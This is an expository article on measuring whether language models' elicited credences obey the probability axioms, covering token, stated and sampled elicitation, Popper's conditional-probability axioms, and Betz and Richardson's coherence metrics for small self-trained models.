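# Testing whether language models' credences obey the probability axioms, and what Popper-function metrics measure

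## Credences, probability axioms and ways of getting a number from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, including numbers. When asked how likely rain is tomorrow, it may answer "70%" or "0.7". People use such numbers to forecast events, to decide which cases a human should look at, and to judge how far to trust an answer. Probability theory has rules for how these numbers must relate. For example, the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 100%, so they cannot be 80% and 40%. Researchers test language models by collecting the numbers a model gives to many related statements and checking whether they follow these rules.

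### Credences and the rules for combining them

A proposition is something that is true or false, such as "it will rain in Oslo tomorrow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies a proposition with the set of possibilities in which it is true. Rain and wind give four possibilities: both, rain alone, wind alone, and neither. The proposition "it will rain" is the set of the first two.

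A credence in a proposition A, written P(A), is a degree of belief in A, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone in Oslo who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A conditional credence, written P(A | B), is the credence in A on the supposition that B is true. The same person might have a credence of 0.75 in rain given wind, because wind in Oslo tends to bring rain, even if she doesn't expect wind.

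For a finite stock of propositions, Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, gives the axioms that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933 as follows:

1. P(A) is never below 0.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not".
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Tests of language models rarely check these directly. They check consequences, and the derivations are short.

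"Rain" and "no rain" exclude each other, so by the third axiom the credence in "rain or no rain" is the sum of the two credences, and by the second axiom that sum is 1. Therefore P(not A) = 1 − P(A). By the same reasoning, the credences in any full list of mutually exclusive alternatives sum to 1.

A conjunction is no more likely than either of its parts. Rain comes either with wind or without it, so P(rain) = P(rain and wind) + P(rain and no wind). The last term cannot be negative, so P(rain and wind) cannot be larger than P(rain). More generally, nobody should believe a statement more strongly than something it implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of a person who mistakenly believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number.

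For "or" with statements that can both be true, adding P(rain) and P(wind) counts the rainy and windy possibility twice. Subtracting it once gives the addition rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Conditional credences enter through the ratio formula, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which holds when P(B) is above 0. Multiplying out gives the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

If the credence in wind is 0.4 and the credence in rain given wind is 0.75, the credence in both must be 0.3. (If P(B) is 0, the ratio has no value. Karl Popper's axioms avoid this problem by taking conditional probability as basic.) Rain can occur with or without wind, and applying the product rule to each case gives the law of total probability. Under this law, P(rain) is the average of P(rain | wind) and P(rain | no wind), weighted by the credences in wind and no wind.

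A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution could have produced all of them. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) uses this definition. Here are two sets of four numbers about the same day.

| Statement | Coherent set | Incoherent set |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wind | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rain and wind | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rain or wind | 0.6 | 0.7 |

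The first column comes from a distribution that gives 0.3 to both, 0.2 to rain alone, 0.1 to wind alone and 0.4 to neither. No distribution yields the second column. Its numbers pass the simple inequalities, since "both" is less likely than either part and "rain or wind" is more likely than either, but the first three numbers fix the fourth at 0.6, not 0.7. The axioms alone show that the set is incoherent but not which number is wrong, because lowering "both" to 0.2 or raising "rain" to 0.6 would repair it as well as changing the 0.7.

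Credences can also be incoherent without violating an equation. Hess and Levine point to a second kind of condition, which follows from the fact that no probability exceeds 1. Credences of 0.8 in rain, 0.7 in wind and 0.4 in both are incoherent even if nobody mentions "rain or wind", because that statement would need a credence of 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1.

One traditional argument that credences should obey the probability axioms is about betting. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a person with credences of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation would pay a total of $105 for two bets, exactly one of which pays out $100, and so would be certain to lose $5. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

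### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherence concerns how credences fit together, so a person can be coherent and still be very wrong about the world. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. She assigns credence 1 to every statement that is true in that outcome and 0 to every other statement. Her credences form a probability distribution with all its weight on one outcome, so she would pass any test of coherence.

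Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Of the statements to which a calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% turn out true. Calibration is measured over many cases, and crude methods can achieve it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that always outputs its own overall accuracy. Similarly, if it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

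He may also be incoherent, because his record on "rain" doesn't constrain what he says about "no rain". *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking system that, for a single case, assigns a probability of 0.7 to the evidence supporting the claim and 0.6 to the evidence not supporting it. Its calibration score can look fine if the evaluator only asks the first question. In practice, this incoherence makes the system's decision depend on whether the question is phrased positively or negatively.

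Calibration and coherence are connected if the evaluator asks about enough related statements. If it rains on 30% of the days when the forecaster says 0.3, it stays dry on the other 70%, so 0.7 is the only calibrated number for "no rain" on those days. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) generalises this into a partial argument that the axioms are the rules for turning calibrated predictions on some sets of statements into calibrated predictions on related sets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) calls calibration an external criterion, orthogonal to coherence. Calibration is external, but "orthogonal" is a little strong, since the link is lost only when a calibration test sticks to one form of question, which an incoherent model can pass.

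### Three ways of getting a number

To apply any of this to a language model, a tester first needs credences, and it is not obvious where to find them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how such a model works. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the first draw may give "David" and the next "Fincher". This loop produces all of the model's text, including the long reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

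When a language model generates text, it computes probabilities for which word comes next. The probability that the next word is "rain" is not the probability that it will rain. Elicitation means getting a number from the model and treating it as the model's credence. There are three main ways to do this.

The first method uses token probabilities, so the tester must have access to them. The tester writes a prompt such as "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow. True or False?" and reads off the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Other tokens usually get some of the probability, so the tester divides the figure for "True" by the sum of the two. If "True" has 0.42 and "False" has 0.18, the credence is 0.7. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this method to have models judge their own proposed answers. They found their larger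 models well calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions, given the right format.

A stated probability is a number that the model writes in its answer, for example in reply to "How likely is it that it will rain in Oslo tomorrow? Reply with one number between 0 and 1." This method works with any model that can hold a conversation, and it lets the model reason before giving the number. It became more common when developers began to fine-tune chat models on human feedback, which some researchers suspected made token probabilities less reliable. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested then-current versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. They found that stated probabilities were typically better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities, often with half the calibration error.

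The last method is sampled frequency, which means asking the model the same question many times and taking the share of responses that give a particular answer. If the tester asks "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow? Answer yes or no." in 100 fresh sessions and the model answers "yes" in 70 of them, its measured credence in rain is 0.7. With open questions, the tester must also decide which answers count as the same. Matta and colleagues draw 16 answers per question, have a language model group those that mean the same thing, and take each group's share of the 16.

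Sampled frequency assumes that the spread of a model's answers matches its uncertainty about the world, as Matta and colleagues state explicitly. There is no general reason why it should. A person who thinks rain is 70% likely and must answer yes or no does best to say "yes" every time. A model that did the same would have a sampled frequency of 1, not 0.7. The other two routes don't need this assumption, but they do need the model to report its own confidence accurately.

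The method used to get probabilities from a model can change the result a great deal. Li and colleagues gave 480 pairs of statements, each a statement and its negation, to the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and compared its token probabilities with the probabilities it stated. The probabilities in each pair should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.293 for token probabilities and 0.122 for stated probabilities. The token probabilities tended to add up to less than 1, and the stated probabilities to slightly more. In 196 pairs, the token probabilities amounted to a "no" to both the statement and its negation. A coherence score therefore depends on both the model and how it is questioned. Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether such numbers reflect credences at all.

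### The design the tests share

The experiments differ in subject matter and scoring but follow the same plan. The tester chooses propositions whose logical relations are known, elicits the model's credence in each one separately, and measures how far the credences are from satisfying the axioms.

Each of Li and colleagues' 160 items is a text to which exactly one of three labels applies. For each label, they ask whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also ask one multiple-choice question per item. The axioms constrain how the ten answers relate. For instance, the three single-label credences should sum to 1, and "not the first label" should get the same credence as "the second or the third". The misfit is the gap between the two sides of an equation, or the amount by which an inequality is violated.

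Eliciting each credence separately matters because a model that can see its earlier 0.7 for rain needs only subtraction to give 0.3 for no rain. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on forecasting questions, both in separate chats and within a single dialogue. When they asked each question in its own chat, more than half of the scenarios broke the axiom under test for almost every combination of model and axiom. Within a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They infer that the models can apply the elementary rules but lack a common representation that persists from one chat to the next. The drop is large, but thirty scenarios per model is a small sample. Andrews and Sarkar also favor separate sessions for a practical reason, which is that in ordinary use related questions reach a model from different people who share no context.

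Using separate sessions adds noise, because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Noise alone will push a pair of answers away from summing to 1. A tester can estimate how much of the misfit comes from noise by repeating the questions. Li and colleagues did this for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and found that its misfit on negations was about five times what repetition noise would produce. Extreme answers cause a different problem. If one credence is near 0 and the other is near 1, their sum has little room to miss 1, so a model can look coherent merely because its answers are extreme.

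*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) addresses both problems in a test of whether seven recent models obey the law of total probability. A typical item describes a news source's track record and its report on some claim. In separate calls, the model estimates how likely the claim is, how likely the source is to be careful or careless, and how likely the claim is in each case. Potash keeps only items whose correct answers lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and asks some of them in three wordings. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the weighted averages of their other answers by less than two percentage points on average. The average difference was larger for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and equal for the two. Most of GLM's difference varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce it, but much of Gemini's stayed the same across wordings.

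Because the axioms supply the standard, a tester can score forecasts without knowing what actually happened, including forecasts of events that are years away, and can score answers to questions nobody can yet answer. Potash also had correct answers, computed from the way the items were built, and found that greater misfit went with greater error in all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, because if two routes to the same probability give different numbers, at least one of them is wrong, though a tester can't tell which from the misfit alone. For Gemini the direct answer was usually further from the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the average built from the parts had the larger error.

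## Popper functions and why they take conditional probability as basic

The ratio formula, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), gives no value when P(B) is 0. This matters for language models because a model can report a credence of 0. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0 to snow in Oslo tomorrow and, in a separate session, a credence of 0.8 to heavy snow on the supposition that it snows. The ratio is then 0/0, so a tester can't use the formula to judge whether 0.8 is acceptable. In 1955 the philosopher Karl Popper published axioms under which the 0.8 is an ordinary conditional credence.

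### Conditions with probability zero

A statement can have probability 0 without being impossible. In the most famous example, a point is chosen at random from the Earth's surface. The equator has no area, so the probability that the point lies exactly on it is 0. But the point could lie there, and if it does, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere seems to be 1/2. In *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, Makinson (2011) credits this example to the mathematician Émile Borel.

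Popper had another reason for wanting to allow conditions with probability 0. According to *Applying Popper's Probability* (Whiting 2014), he thought that every universal theory has probability 0 in an infinite universe, because it amounts to infinitely many separate claims, each less than certain. He still wanted to say how probable some evidence would be if the theory were true, which requires using the theory as the condition. Whiting correctly objects that an infinite product of numbers below 1 need not be 0. The equator example still shows that such conditions are needed, because it doesn't depend on Popper's argument.

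There are simpler repairs than new axioms, but each has a problem. Rudolf Carnap allowed only contradictions to have probability 0. Makinson points out that this restriction fails as soon as someone learns anything. After learning that it rained, she gives probability 0 to "it did not rain", which is false but not contradictory. One could also set P(A | B) to 1 for every A whenever P(B) is 0, but then if snow had probability 0, heavy snow and light snow would both be certain given snow. A third repair replaces the equator with a narrow band around it and lets the band shrink. The answer is 1/2 if every band has the same width all the way round, and higher if the bands are thicker in the west, so the result depends on a choice that isn't part of the question.

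### Popper's axioms

Popper started from a function that assigns a number P(A | B) to every pair of statements, with no ratio behind it. He simplified his first system within a few years. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, gives the later version in modern notation. It has six axioms:

1. Not all conditional probabilities are equal: P(A | B) ≠ P(C | D) for some A, B, C and D.
2. Statements that are equally probable under every condition have the same effect as conditions: if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every C, then P(D | A) = P(D | B) for every D.
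3. All statements are equally probable given themselves: P(A | A) = P(B | B).
4. A conjunction is never more probable than its first part: P(A and B | C) ≤ P(A | C).
5. Conjunctions obey a multiplication rule: P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).
6. A statement and its negation share out the whole probability, with one exception: P(A | B) + P(not A | B) = P(B | B), unless P(C | B) = P(B | B) for every C.

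Popper derived the bounds 0 and 1 from his axioms, which don't contain either number. If k is the probability of a statement given itself, the axioms imply that every probability lies between 0 and k and that k = k², so k is either 0 or 1. If k were 0, every probability would be 0, which the first axiom rules out. So P(A | A) = 1, a property called reflexivity.

Koons's *Popper Functions* (2025) gives a variant that also has six conditions. It assumes P(A | A) = 1 outright, keeps the multiplication rule and the complement rule with its exception, and replaces the second and fourth axioms with two rules about order, known as commutation. "A and B" and "B and A" must be equally probable, and supposing either one must have the same effect. This version is easier to test because checking a change of order takes two questions, whereas no finite number of questions could show that two statements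 are equally probable under every condition. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson later turned four conditions of this kind into scores for language models.

In *Probabilistic Substitutivity at a Reduced Price* (2011), Miller explains that only one of the two order rules, the one for order within the statement being assessed, follows from simpler axioms. The rule for order within the condition needs its own axiom or something equivalent, such as the second axiom above. Popper showed this with a toy system of three elements, a, b and c, in which b has probability 0 given "c and a" but probability 1 given "a and c". A system could therefore satisfy the multiplication rule and still change its answer when someone lists the same two facts in a different order.

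To get unconditional probabilities back, take a statement T that is true by logic alone, such as "it will rain or it will not", and define P(A) as P(A | T). Supposing T adds no information. With T as the condition C, the multiplication rule becomes

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

which is the familiar product rule. If P(B) is above 0, dividing by it gives the ratio formula. If P(B) is 0, the equation reads 0 = P(A | B) × 0 and holds for any value of P(A | B).

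Popper's system agrees with the ratio formula whenever the condition has a probability above 0. When the condition has probability 0, the formula has no value and the unconditional probabilities don't determine the conditional ones, so Popper had to take conditional probability as basic. For example, two forecasters could agree on every unconditional credence, including 0 for snow, and still disagree about how likely heavy snow is given that it snows.

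### Abnormal conditions and the exception for complements

The exception in the sixth axiom is there because of contradictory conditions. Let K be the statement "rain and no rain".

1. By reflexivity, P(rain and no rain | K) = 1.
2. By the multiplication rule, P(rain and no rain | K) = P(rain | no rain and K) × P(no rain | K). Neither factor can exceed 1, so their product is 1 only if both are 1. Therefore P(no rain | K) = 1.
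3. By commutation, P(no rain and rain | K) = 1 too, and the same step gives P(rain | K) = 1.

The probabilities of rain and no rain given K add up to 2. Without an exception, the complement rule would require them to add up to 1, and Whiting reaches 2 = 1 through a similar derivation. The rule avoids this contradiction by exempting conditions under which every statement has probability 1. K must be such a condition because the sum isn't 1, so even "the Moon is made of cheese" has probability 1 given K. Similarly, in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction.

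The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called conditions of this kind abnormal and all others normal. A Popper function behaves like an ordinary probability function given any normal condition. An abnormal statement has probability 0 under every normal condition.

Contradictions are always abnormal, and statements with a positive unconditional probability are always normal. Makinson compares five systems by how they treat the remaining statements, which are consistent but have probability 0, such as "the point lies on the equator".

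| System | Consistent conditions with probability 0 |
|---|---|
| Carnap | None exist |
| Ratio formula, with 1 where it has no value | All are abnormal |
| Hosiasson-Lindenbaum | All are normal |
| Popper | Each may be normal or abnormal |
| Van Fraassen | As in Popper's system, but a function that gives 1 to everything also counts |

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum published her axioms in 1940, fifteen years before Popper. Makinson regards the choice between her system and Popper's as a matter of policy, not correctness. He also shows that the systems are closer than they appear, because any Popper function satisfies her axioms if we strengthen the background logic so that every abnormal statement counts as a contradiction.

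Abnormal conditions also limit what Popper functions can describe. Easwaran considers someone who learns A, later learns not A, and each time adds the new information to what she already supposes. Her condition is then a contradiction, so all her probabilities are 1 and useless to her. Popper functions can describe learning something surprising, but not withdrawing something already accepted. This can easily come up in a prompt, which may contain a statement and, a few lines later, its correction.

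### A worked example with two distributions

One way to build a Popper function is to list several distributions in order of priority. In the example below, the forecaster uses the second distribution only for suppositions to which the first gives probability 0.

| | Sun | Rain | Heavy snow | Light snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

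P(A | B) is the value the ratio formula gives under the first distribution in the list that assigns B a positive probability. If no distribution does, B is abnormal and P(A | B) is 1.

Unconditional probabilities come from the first distribution, because it gives the tautology probability 1. Thus P(sun) is 0.7, P(rain) is 0.3 and P(snow) is 0. If the forecaster supposes snow, she can't use the first distribution, because it gives snow probability 0. The second gives snow probability 1, so P(heavy | snow) = 0.8 / 1 = 0.8. If she supposes "rain or snow", she can use the first distribution, which gives rain 0.3, so P(rain | rain or snow) = 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. Fog is logically consistent but has probability 0 in both distributions, so she can't use either one to condition on it, and P(sun | fog) and P(no sun | fog) are both 1.

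The multiplication rule holds across the two levels. For instance, P(heavy and snow | rain or snow) should equal P(heavy | snow) × P(snow | rain or snow), and both sides are 0 (the right side is 0.8 × 0). The axioms also constrain credences under the supposition of snow, even when the credence in snow is 0. A model that gave 0.8 to "heavy" and 0.3 to "not heavy" under that supposition would violate the complement rule.

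The snow example also answers Whiting's criticism that Popper's system doesn't solve the equator problem. Whiting notes that the axioms force no particular value for P(A | B) when B is consistent but has probability 0. He then adds an axiom, which he says Popper intended, that makes every such B abnormal. With this axiom, the western hemisphere gets probability 1 instead of 1/2. But the axiom doesn't follow from Popper's six, because the snow example satisfies them and has a normal condition with probability 0. Whiting's result therefore counts against the second system in the table of five but not against Popper's own, which permits the answer 1/2 without requiring it.

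### Ordered lists and Rényi's spaces

John Kemeny proved in 1955 that the construction with ordered distributions is fully general for finite languages. As Easwaran reports the result, every Popper function on a finite stock of basic sentences comes from a list of distributions m₁, m₂ and so on, in which no complete description of the situation gets a positive probability more than once. If B is normal, and i is the first number for which mᵢ(B) is above 0, then

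P(A | B) = mᵢ(A and B) / mᵢ(B)

Experiments on language models always use finitely many propositions, so this result extends coherence to conditions with probability 0. A set of conditional credences fits Popper's axioms if some ordered list of distributions could produce all of them.

Game theorists call these lists lexicographic probability systems because they go through the distributions in order, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. They need the lists to model players who must respond to a move they had been certain nobody would make. In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (2018), Halpern describes an agent who has a sequence of hypotheses about how the world works and drops the first when she observes something it gave probability 0. He also explains a two-level list as a single distribution containing an infinitesimal, a positive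 number smaller than every ordinary positive number. If snow has the infinitesimal probability ε and heavy snow has 0.8ε, the ratio formula works again and gives a probability of 0.8 for heavy snow given snow.

Popper's axioms do not obviously describe probability. Brickhill and Horsten (2018) address this doubt in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* by proving that Popper functions and a certain class of infinitesimal probabilities approximate each other to within an infinitesimal. Anyone who accepts those infinitesimal probabilities therefore has a reason to accept Popper functions.

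The ordered list can fail when there are infinitely many basic sentences. Easwaran gives an example that Halpern attributes to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which amounts to a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. If a condition leaves finitely many tickets in play, they are all equally likely. If it leaves infinitely many, any finite group of tickets has probability 0. This function satisfies Popper's axioms, but an ordered list can't represent it. Any two tickets are equally likely given that one of them wins, so all the tickets would need the same positive weight in the same distribution, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to 1.

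Also in 1955, the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published a different theory that takes conditional probability as basic. A conditional probability space begins with a set of possibilities, a collection of events, and a smaller collection of events that may serve as conditions. The smaller collection never includes the empty event, so Rényi needs no exception for conditioning on contradictions.

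Rényi mainly wanted to handle cases with no unconditional probability to start from. For example, a uniform distribution over all the positive whole numbers can't give each number the same positive probability, but the probability that a number is even, given that it lies between 1 and 10, is 1/2. Philosophers often mention Popper and Rényi together, which Easwaran warns is misleading. Rényi's early theory includes Popper-like functions as a special case, but his later version requires a condition to have positive probability within any larger condition. That rules out the snow example, where snow has probability 0 given "any weather".

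### Sentences instead of events

Kolmogorov's theory starts with a set of possibilities and treats propositions as subsets of it, whereas Popper's starts with sentences. Popper assumed only that one can join two sentences with "and" and put "not" in front of a sentence, without assuming what either word means. He derived the logic of both words from his axioms, including that "A and B" is interchangeable with "B and A", that two negations cancel out, and, more generally, that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability under every condition and can replace each other as conditions without changing any probability.

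Popper functions appeal to people testing language models because a model takes in text and returns numbers about further text, so testers don't have to decide which set of possible worlds its credences cover. A two-place function also seems a natural description, since there is always some text before the answer. Rewording a sentence becomes a test, because a model that gives different credences to logically equivalent sentences can't be a Popper function. However, the fit is only formal, and it leaves open whether a statement placed in a prompt is really a condition.

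Working with sentences also hides a difficulty, which Easwaran shows with meridians, the great circles through the poles. A third of each meridian lies within 30 degrees of a pole, so if a point is equally likely to be anywhere along a known meridian, it has a 1/3 chance of being that close to a pole. Averaging over all the meridians should then give 1/3 for the whole globe, but those polar regions cover only about 13% of its surface. One remedy is to make the conditional probability depend on the family of alternatives from which the condition comes, but a function of just two statements can't do this. Popper's own system avoids the problem because its sentences are finite and can't express an average over infinitely many cases. Easwaran considers this a drawback for scientific use, but it doesn't matter in a test with a few hundred sentences.

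## Betz and Richardson's Popper metrics on small trained models

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Kyle Richardson, of the Allen Institute for AI, turned Popper's conditions into scores for language models. They trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language, which let them control all the training text. They then tracked the models' credences as the models continued training on self-generated texts. The models were tiny even for 2023 and can handle only this language, so the results don't carry over directly to current chat models.

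Betz and Richardson asked whether a model trained only to fill in missing words can hold coherent credences and revise them sensibly. They point out that this question is about what is possible. A single success would show that it is possible, even if other attempts failed, so a toy language is a reasonable place to look.

### A language for putting things in order

The language has 200 names and two letters, R and S, that stand for relations. Every sentence is a name, a letter and another name. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, used the same language and explained it with tennis players. In their illustration, aRb means that player a is taller than player b, and aSb means that a is shorter than b. No two players have the same height. Four rules make up the logic:

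- Nobody is taller than herself.
- If a is taller than b, then b is not taller than a.
- "a is taller than b" is equivalent to "b is shorter than a".
- If a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c.

A possible world is a complete ranking of the 200 players. The language has no words for "and", "or" or "not", but writing sentences one after another works as "and", and swapping R for S works as "not", because without ties aSb is true exactly when aRb is false. Swapping both the letter and the order of the names keeps the meaning the same, so aRb is equivalent to bSa.

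### Reading a credence from a missing letter

All the models use the T5 architecture, which takes in one text and produces another. To get a model's credence in aRb, Betz and Richardson remove the R and give the model "a ? b", where the question mark stands for the gap. The model computes a probability for each token that could fill the gap, and they take the probability of R as the credence. For a conditional credence, they put the condition in front. For example, the credence in aRb given bRc and cSd is the probability of R when the input is "bRc cSd a ? b".

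This method almost guarantees that a model meets one of Popper's conditions. Removing the letter between a and b turns aRb and its negation aSb into the same text, so both credences come from a single computation. They must add up to 1 unless the model gives some probability to tokens that don't belong in the gap.

### Four scores from five conditions

Betz and Richardson start from five conditions that they adapt from Koons. Below, A and B are single sentences, C is a text of one or more sentences, and AB is A followed by B.

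1. Reflexivity: P(A | A) = 1
2. Commutation in the statement: P(AB | C) = P(BA | C)
3. Commutation in the condition: P(A | BC) = P(A | CB)
4. Complement: P(A | C) + P(not A | C) = 1
5. Multiplication: P(AB | C) = P(A | BC) × P(B | C)

The complement condition omits the exception that Popper's axioms need when C is contradictory. The omission doesn't matter here, because Betz and Richardson only use consistent texts as C.

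Betz and Richardson had to adapt the conditions in two ways. The language can negate only single sentences, since denying "aRb and bRc" would require an "or", so they restrict the complement condition to single sentences. They also could not test conditions 2 and 5 as stated, because both contain a credence for a pair of sentences, and their method fills one gap at a time and yields no such credence.

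They test a consequence of the two instead. By multiplication, P(AB | C) equals P(A | BC) × P(B | C), and P(BA | C) equals P(B | AC) × P(A | C). Commutation makes the two left sides equal, so the right sides must be equal too. Writing Bel for a model's measured credence, the condition becomes

Bel(A | BC) × Bel(B | C) = Bel(B | AC) × Bel(A | C)

Each side is a way to calculate how likely A and B are together, one starting from B and the other from A. The replacement loses less than it seems to, because if we defined the credence in AB as the product on the left, condition 5 would hold by definition and condition 2 would become this equation.

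Each of the four Popper metrics is a mean squared difference between the two sides of a condition:

- Reflexivity: the mean of (1 − Bel(A | A))²
- Commutation: the mean of (Bel(A | BC) − Bel(A | CB))²
- Complement: the mean of (1 − Bel(A | C) − Bel(not A | C))²
- Multiplication: the mean of (Bel(A | BC) × Bel(B | C) − Bel(B | AC) × Bel(A | C))²

Betz and Richardson compute the means over 1,024 random triples of A, B and C, where C has at most three sentences. They regard the scores as practical stand-ins for the distance between a model's credences and the nearest coherent ones.

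Suppose a model gives these credences for one triple: Bel(A | A) = 0.6, Bel(A | BC) = 0.7, Bel(A | CB) = 0.6, Bel(A | C) = 0.5, Bel(not A | C) = 0.48, Bel(B | C) = 0.8 and Bel(B | AC) = 0.9. The triple then contributes the following amounts.

| Score | One side | Other side | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Commutation | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Complement | 1 | 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98 | 0.0004 |
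| Multiplication | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.0121 |

Squaring makes the scores look small. A commutation score of 0.01 means that changing the order of the condition typically moves a credence by about 0.1.

### Scores for logic

Apart from negation, the Popper metrics ignore what the sentences mean. Betz and Richardson therefore add consistency metrics, which check credences against the rules of the language. Three of these are again mean squared differences:

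- Entailment: if the premises in a text imply A, the credence in A given that text should be 1. The texts contain up to two premises and up to three irrelevant sentences.
- Equivalence: aRb and bSa should get the same credence.
- Equivalence in the condition: replacing a sentence in the condition with its equivalent should change nothing.

Unlike the complement score, the equivalence score can test whether a model's answers to two different questions agree. The sentence bSa leaves the gap "b ? a", which is a different question from "a ? b", and the method doesn't force the two answers to match. The equivalence score is the closest counterpart here to the negation tests in other experiments.

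The last rule concerns transitivity:

Bel(aRc) ≥ Bel(aRb) × Bel(bRc)

Betz and Richardson record how often a model violates this inequality and by how much. They acknowledge that it isn't a law of probability, and coherent credences can violate it. Suppose three rankings from tallest to shortest are equally likely: abc, bca and cab. Then the probability that a is taller than b is 2/3, that b is taller than c is 2/3, and that a is taller than c is 1/3. The product of the first two is 4/9, which is more than 1/3, so these credences violate the inequality even though they come from a probability distribution. A high rate of transitivity violations therefore doesn't prove that a model's credences are incoherent.

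### Scores for learning

The Bayesian metrics apply when a model learns a new fact E. For any sentence A, they compare three numbers: the model's credence in A after learning E, its credence in A given E after learning E, and its credence in A given E before learning E. For an ideal Bayesian, all three are equal.

Suppose that before learning E a model had a credence of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in A given E. After learning E, it should have a credence of 0.8 in A. If its credence in A is now 0.7, and its credence in A given E is now 0.75, it has come close but missed all three equalities:

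- 0.7 should equal 0.75, because E is now certain and supposing it adds nothing. Betz and Richardson call this synchronic learning.
- 0.7 should equal 0.8, the earlier conditional credence. This is conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning.
- 0.75 should equal 0.8, because learning E is no reason to change what one believes on the supposition of E.

The first equality is much weaker than the second. A model could satisfy it by leaving its credence in A at 0.2 and lowering its credence in A given E to 0.2, which would discard the connection between A and E instead of using it.

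Betz and Richardson measure each gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two credences p and q, it is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is 0 only if p = q. They average it over 1,024 sentences and take the earlier credence as the mean over the 50 training steps before the model receives E. Their analysis focuses on sentences for which E makes a large difference, because a model can score well on the others even if its credences barely change.

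### Authors who disagree, and a model that trains on its own texts

The training texts in each corpus come from 15 simulated authors, each of whom believes a ranking of some of the 200 names. The authors share part of the ranking, between 5% and 75% of the names depending on the corpus, and otherwise disagree at random. Each text is consistent and states only what its author believes. Many passages are small arguments, such as aRb and bRc followed by aRc.

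In half of the corpora, authors can state any comparison they believe. In the other half, they can compare only names fewer than 50 places apart in their ranking, so readers have to infer the rest. With fifteen levels of agreement, two kinds of author and two corpora for each combination, there are 60 corpora of 100,000 texts each. Betz and Richardson trained one model on each corpus to fill gaps and continue unfinished texts.

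Each of the 60 models then went through four separate runs of self-training, which makes 240 runs of 300 steps. One step works as follows:

1. The program builds 200 prompts from sentences in which the model has a high credence, and the model writes five texts for each prompt.
2. A filter keeps texts that have at least six well-formed sentences and score in the top quarter by the model's own probabilities.
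3. The program removes the letter from each remaining sentence, and the model trains on restoring it. For every ten of the model's own sentences, the program mixes in four from the original corpus.

Because the corpus is full of arguments, the model tends to continue a prompt with conclusions that follow from it. Training on those conclusions raises the model's credence in them. Betz and Richardson compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical term for gradually adjusting one's beliefs until they fit together.

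### What self-training changed

Betz and Richardson plot the Popper scores over training and describe in the text which way each score changes.

| Popper metric | Before self-training | Effect of self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Poor | Still poor |
| Commutation | Poor | Clear improvement |
| Complement | Good | No further effect |
| Multiplication | Poor | Clear improvement |

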